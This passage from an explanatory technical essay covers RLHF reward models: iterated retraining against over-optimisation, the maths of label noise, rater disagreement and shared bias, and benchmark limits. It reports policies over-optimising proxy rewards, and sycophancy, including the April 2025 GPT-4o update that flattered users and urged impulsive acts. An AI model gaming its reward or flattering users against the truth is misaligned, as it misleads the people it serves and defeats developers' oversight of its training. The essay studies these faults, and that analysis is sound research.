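With normal errors, fewer quantiles always make the top group worse. With the blind spot, quality is highest at around K = 10, and at K = 50 half of the top group is the overrated texts. A designer who does not know which kind of error a reward model makes cannot choose K from the rewards alone, and needs people to judge texts from the top group at several values of K. If training continues for many rounds, a small K only delays the problem, because each round selects again from the last round's output.

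### Fresh labels on new samples

The remaining remedy is to correct the ranking by retraining the reward model with new human comparisons of the current policy's outputs. If the policy has begun to produce text that the reward model overrates, the new comparisons will include that text.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit of training a new reward model for each stage. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, the final gold score should be b d log k higher than with a single stage. A second stage adds 0.69 times b d, a third adds 0.41 and a fourth 0.29. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up.

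In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four such rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied labels for 1,000 instructions in each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, roughly as the formula would suggest, and some over-optimisation remained. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

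Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of the gain came from quantity, since the fourth round's model had four times as much data as the first's. But reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so labels on new samples help even when the amount of data stays the same.

The policy's starting point mattered just as much. The most reliable approach was to restart each round from the original fine-tuned model and train it against the improved reward model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. By then its outputs were so uniform that it had little variety left to learn from.

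Quark continues training from its latest policy, so it may have the same difficulty. Its data pool could offer a solution, though nobody appears to have tested it. After retraining the reward model, a designer could rescore the whole pool and sort it into new quantiles without new human labels. Overrated texts that had the top token would move to a lower one and become examples of what to avoid. The designer could then train the reference model afresh on the re-sorted pool. The resulting policy would learn the corrected ranking without ever having learned the old mistakes.

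## Preference labels: random error, disagreement and shared bias

Retraining a reward model on new comparisons corrects its ranking only if the new labels are sound. A rater may make a random error, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. Raters may disagree because they want different things. Most raters may also share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, that leads them to the same wrong choice. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the sources of disagreement among annotators, similarly distinguishes random from systematic variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind.

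### What random errors do to a ranking

Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but record the wrong choice in a fifth of cases, whichever answer they prefer. A then wins a recorded comparison if the rater prefers A and records it correctly (0.8 × 0.8) or prefers B and slips (0.2 × 0.2). The total is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. In general, an error rate of ε turns a true preference p into

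p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε) p

For any ε below 0.5, p′ rises with p and is above one half exactly when p is, so the better answer still wins most of its comparisons. If raters compare every pair in a longer list equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by their number of wins. Random errors shrink the differences in wins without changing the ranking.

The errors do make the order harder to detect. They shrink every preference's distance from 50% to 0.6 times its original size, and the number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. A close pair therefore needs 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many labels. The pair above needs about 3.8 times as many, because votes that split 68 to 32 also vary more than votes that split 80 to 20.

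The gap between the fitted scores also shrinks, from 1.39 to 0.75. This would weaken training in reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty. Label errors would harm Quark only when they swap the order of two answers, which is most likely when the answers are nearly equal.

A designer who knows the error rate can correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for DPO, and the same algebra works for a reward model:

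corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label as recorded) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

For the earlier pair of answers with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, setting ε to 0.2 changes the loss from 0.31 to −0.02 if the label agrees with the scores, and from 1.31 to 1.65 if it contradicts them. Four correct labels and one wrong one now give an average loss of 0.31, the same as the uncorrected loss for a correct label. The correction removes the distortion on average, but it widens the difference between the two losses, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

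### How often raters agree

OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs of Reddit summaries. Agreement is lower for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports 63% agreement between researchers and annotators, and the 50 people Wu recruited agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements behind two other collections, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They found a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

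The error rates implied by these figures depend on why people disagree. If every comparison has a right answer and two people err independently at the same rate ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25%. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, the annotators' error rate would be 37%. If the two groups wanted different things, neither 25% nor 37% would measure error.

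This may explain why published estimates vary so much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) give a range of 20% to 40% in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, but they count any departure from an expert's choice or another standard as noise, including honest differences of opinion.

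### Adding errors on purpose

To measure the effect on a finished policy, Gao, Alon and Metzler treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct. They sampled answers from a much smaller language model, labelled pairs of them with the reward model, and made a chosen share of the labels wrong. They then trained the small model on these pairs with DPO and counted how often its new answers scored above its old ones.

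Up to an error rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of label error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40% the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, but it made the model worse at 50%. A stronger KL penalty did not reduce the damage.

Gao, Alon and Metzler tried random label reversals, reversals that were more likely for close pairs, and noise added to each answer's score. They found that all three did about the same harm at the same error rate, and concluded that the rate matters more than the type. However, none of these errors favoured a feature of the text, such as length, so the conclusion does not cover shared bias.

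Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the resulting data. With 10% reversed, accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although the reward model's choice changed on 11% of pairs. About 6% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Retraining on clean labels would probably have changed some choices too. Still, the result shows that a reward model can change its choice on many pairs while its accuracy hardly changes.

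Which labels are wrong also matters. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the smaller reward model changed its choice on 40% of pairs, compared with only 23% when the reversed labels were on the 30% with the largest differences. Raters probably make the most mistakes on close pairs, so real errors may do more harm than the same number of random ones.

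Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers and scored the picks with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of picking the best answer shrank as the error rate rose and disappeared at 50%. The scores from the flawed reward models still rose with the number of answers, because the maximum of a larger set of scores tends to be higher.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with arbitrary ones instead of reversing them, so some of the new labels were right by chance. With a quarter of the labels replaced, its reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better answer in fixed pairs. This was close to its score with clean labels. It scored 0.757 with half replaced and 0.532, near chance, with all replaced. Reward models therefore tolerate a good deal of random error if there are enough labels,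 though accuracy on fixed pairs understates how much their rankings change.

### Three raters without a common ranking

More careful raters would make fewer errors, but they might still disagree. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One rater may care most about accuracy, another about referring the user to a doctor, and another about not frightening them. Suppose answer A lists the likely causes accurately, B sends the user to a doctor, and C offers reassurance. Three raters might rank them like this:

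| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Each rater is consistent, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle like the one in the QRPO example. The group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Every answer wins three of its six comparisons, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score.

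To see how weakly the data hold the scores together, raise A's score by d and leave the other two at zero. The average loss for A against B plus the average loss for A against C is

−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest at d = 0, where it is 1.386, and rises only to 1.389 at d = 0.1. A slight tendency that the network learned elsewhere, such as scoring lists a little higher, is therefore enough to break the tie and decide which answer gets the top token. Adding three thousand more raters who split the same way would not break the tie.

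Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can combine individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness conditions. Lambert's *Lecture 8* cites the theorem as one reason to doubt that a single score can represent many people's preferences.

Disagreement causes problems even when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, and the reference model writes both equally often. The Bradley–Terry scores then differ by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. In reinforcement learning with β = 1, the best policy writes the short answer 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With two per-prompt quantiles, the top token represents only the short answer, whether 51% or 99% of raters preferred it.

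### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues found disagreement strong enough to count as diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They read 100 of these pairs from each collection to list the causes of disagreement, and three of the researchers then sorted another 50 from each by cause. The table shows how often each cause applied. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

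| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
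| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether gold or silver is better for a gift necklace. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and either could suit some users. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators reflects individual taste rather than mistakes.

The table supports the claim that many disagreements have a sensible cause. It gives weaker evidence that raters rarely make mistakes, because none of the ten causes is simple rater error. The row for errors covers faults in the answers, which some raters missed or judged less serious than others did. Someone who looks for a reason behind every disagreement will usually find one, especially when the answers differ in length.

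Buyl and colleagues studied how annotators weighed principles against each other in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. They concluded that annotators had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Reward models fitted to the labels could closely reproduce the annotators' priorities, but reinforcement learning did not always transfer them to the policy.

### Scores that show a split

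Zhang and colleagues found that a small score gap in Bradley–Terry reward models did not reliably identify pairs on which raters disagreed. When they compared a pair that strongly divided raters with one that did not, the divided pair had the smaller gap only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's did not help.

Their alternative reward model predicts both a mean and a variance for each answer's reward. It treats a rater's choice as depending on the difference between two random draws, one for each answer, and counts a difference below 0.5 as a tie. The model picked out the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted preferences as accurately as an ordinary reward model. This is an improvement, but the model would still misjudge many pairs. A designer who ranked answers by their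 mean reward could use the variance to leave the most divisive ones out of training.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that assigns a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The model can therefore distinguish an answer that half of all readers would rate 1 and half would rate 9 from one that everybody would rate 5, even though both average 5. But the training loss always favours raising the preferred answer's rating and lowering the rejected answer's, so one label per pair may not teach the model where readers disagree.

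Other researchers have proposed separate reward models for individual users or groups. Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a clear ranking, so giving each of them a reward model would avoid the tie. In quantile-conditioned fine-tuning, the designer could add a group label next to the reward token, before the prompt. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work of this kind relied on simulated disagreements. Someone also has to decide which group's ranking a given user should receive.

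### Why more labels do not remove a shared bias

Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but every rater unknowingly adds 0.8 to the long answer for its length. Raters then choose the long answer with probability σ(0.3), or 57% of the time. The table compares this case with the earlier one, where raters made random errors and A won 68% of the recorded comparisons.

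| Chance that the labels favour the better answer | Random error | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 68% | 43% |
| Majority of 3 | 76% | 39% |
| Majority of 101 | Over 99.9% | 7% |

Extra labels make the correct order more certain when errors are random, but they don't remove a bias that the raters share. Here, adding labels increases confidence in the wrong order, and the reward model's estimate settles with the worse answer ahead by 0.3. Testing on held-out comparisons by the same raters would not reveal the error, because those labels have the same bias.

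The labellers who rewarded copied sentences in 2019 had a shared bias, and so did the raters behind any reward model that overrates length. Zhang and colleagues point out that raters as a whole tend to favour long answers, but that length is also the most common source of disagreement between individuals.

Random error in the labels can make a reward model rely more on length. As Wu reversed more labels, the model's scores depended more on the length of the answer. The correlation was 0.16 with unaltered labels and 0.39 with half of them reversed, although Wu appears to have used a different correlation measure for each figure. Labels that are half reversed contain no information about quality, but the reward model still ranked answers partly by length, which was easy to pick up.

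*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests whether training methods can withstand such a pattern. It reversed labels according to length so that the data favoured short answers, then compared several methods meant to tolerate wrong labels. Its own method, GAPO, was the most accurate with both these errors and random ones. The experiment could measure accuracy because it kept the original labels, but a developer with biased raters has no such labels to check against.

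### Agreement with the user

Raters can also favour answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes at the expense of the truth. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants. In existing preference data, they also found that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that this held after Sharma and colleagues had controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

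Shapira and colleagues work out how raters' preference for agreement affects the policy. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them exactly, so random error has no effect. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they pair every answer that agrees with the belief with every answer that corrects it, and calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair. The learned reward gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

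A count of wins can favour a different answer from the average reward. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. It wins 54% of comparisons overall. But its log-odds of winning are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, so their average is about −0.1 and the average reward favours correction.

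For best-of-N, the result depends on quantiles. The share of agreeing answers changes by

N × covariance(agreement, q^(N − 1))

where agreement is 1 or 0 and q is the answer's quantile reward, as in QRPO. If 30% of the answers agree and their average quantile is 0.6 instead of 0.5, choosing the better of two raises the share by 2 × 0.3 × 0.1, to 36%. In an ideal round of Quark with per-prompt quantiles, the new share is whatever share of the top group agrees with the user. The size of the scores plays no role, but a modest bias can still fill the top group with agreeing answers if it applies to many of them.

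To measure how often rewards favour agreement with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts. Because the model was told whether to agree or correct, its answers may differ from what it would write without those instructions.

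The score gap predicted how selection would change another model's answers. As N grew, best-of-N selection made answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. Sycophancy therefore grows where the labels, and the reward model trained on them, favour agreement, and is not an inevitable result of learning from people.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters favor answers that agree with the user. Such answers may feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's misconception. If the second reason is important, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They offer this as a conjecture and have not tested it.

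Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. With quantiles, a designer could get a similar effect by ranking the agreeing and the correcting answers to a prompt separately, so that the proportion of each kind is the same in every group. Both remedies need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief only by omission.

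### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updates its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update it discusses added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in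 check".

A new signal can have this effect without any change to the main one. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward, but 2 points lower on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With a weight of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on the ratings, the frank answer leads by 0.4. If the weights shift gradually to 0.6 and 0.4, the ranking reverses and the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

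Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, an arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy. A user who asks whether to quit a job and hears that it is a brave idea can give a thumbs up long before finding out whether the advice was good. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

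Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial had much the same bias as the new reward signal. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

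The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

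This is the clearest public case of a biased preference signal changing a widely used model, but all the evidence comes from OpenAI. The company calls its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes.

### Curating the labels

Developers commonly try to improve preference labels by removing disputed pairs before training. NVIDIA left pairs with high disagreement out of the published HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues restored them and had about 12,000. Removing such pairs makes the training set more consistent, but the policy will still produce answers that people disagree about, and the reward model will have less information for ranking them.

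Expert raters should help where an answer can be correct or incorrect, since non-specialists may miss mistakes. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite a study in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' choices were wrong by this kind of standard. The GPT-4o testers also noticed a fault that ordinary users' votes did not reveal. But expertise does not settle whether reassurance matters more than completeness. Companies also rarely publish their labels, so it is hard to know how much experts have improved commercial models. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections as the best open examples with a documented method. Lambert also says that a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000 and that much of the first batches is thrown out.

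Wu's experiment suggests that asking raters for written reasons may not be a reliable check on careless choices. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They didn't notice the switch in 91% of these 200 trials, and their explanations were as long as those for their actual choices and took about as much time to write.

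In one case, the participant praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it confused Lucifer with a planet. Some explanations fit the participant's original choice, so a few people may have remembered that choice but not objected to the swap. The page also hid the other answer, which made the swap harder to spot than it would be in ordinary labelling. Even so, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a rater had a firm preference.

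Language models can check labels cheaply. If a person and a model each err on 25% of pairs, independently of each other, they agree on 62.5% of pairs, and only 10% of the labels they agree on are wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested a related method, which keeps only the pairs on which a model is confident, and found that it clearly helped with some types of error. The calculation fails if the person and the model share a bias, because discarding the labels they disagree on then removes many correct labels.

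Language models used as judges also have weaknesses. Wu asked 15 of them to choose between answers and then pressed them to switch. Among the 13 models with reliable results, the median rate of switching was 91%. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular collection of answers rated by a language model. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data months after its release.

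*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds a different kind of label, which marks some answers as good, normal or bad. Like SteerLM's ratings, these labels put answers to different prompts on a common scale. The gain in accuracy was small, with the average score on newer benchmarks rising by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size.

### What benchmark scores predict

RewardBench was the standard test of reward models, but *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* excludes it from one average because some reward models may have trained on its data. The table gives some of the accuracies the paper reports. PPE is a benchmark with one part on human preferences and another on whether answers are correct. RMB is another recent benchmark.

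| Reward model or judge | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |

A developer could choose a different reward model depending on which benchmark they used. The Skywork model has the highest score on RewardBench and the lowest average on the other tests. ArmoRM, which supplied the rewards for QRPO's chat experiments, falls from 90% on RewardBench to little more than 60% on the others. The newer benchmarks also rank the models differently from one another. DeepSeek's model is the best of the five on both parts of PPE but the worst on RMB.

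None of these scores measures what happens after training. Lambert calls accuracy on such benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy", because the reward model is a proxy for people's preferences and its accuracy is a proxy for the quality of the policy. Wu's results support this caution, since a tenth of the labels could be wrong with hardly any effect on accuracy. Shapira and colleagues' test predicted more because it measured only one fault, on answers to the prompts in question. They could tell from the sign of the gap whether stronger selection would make that fault more or less common.
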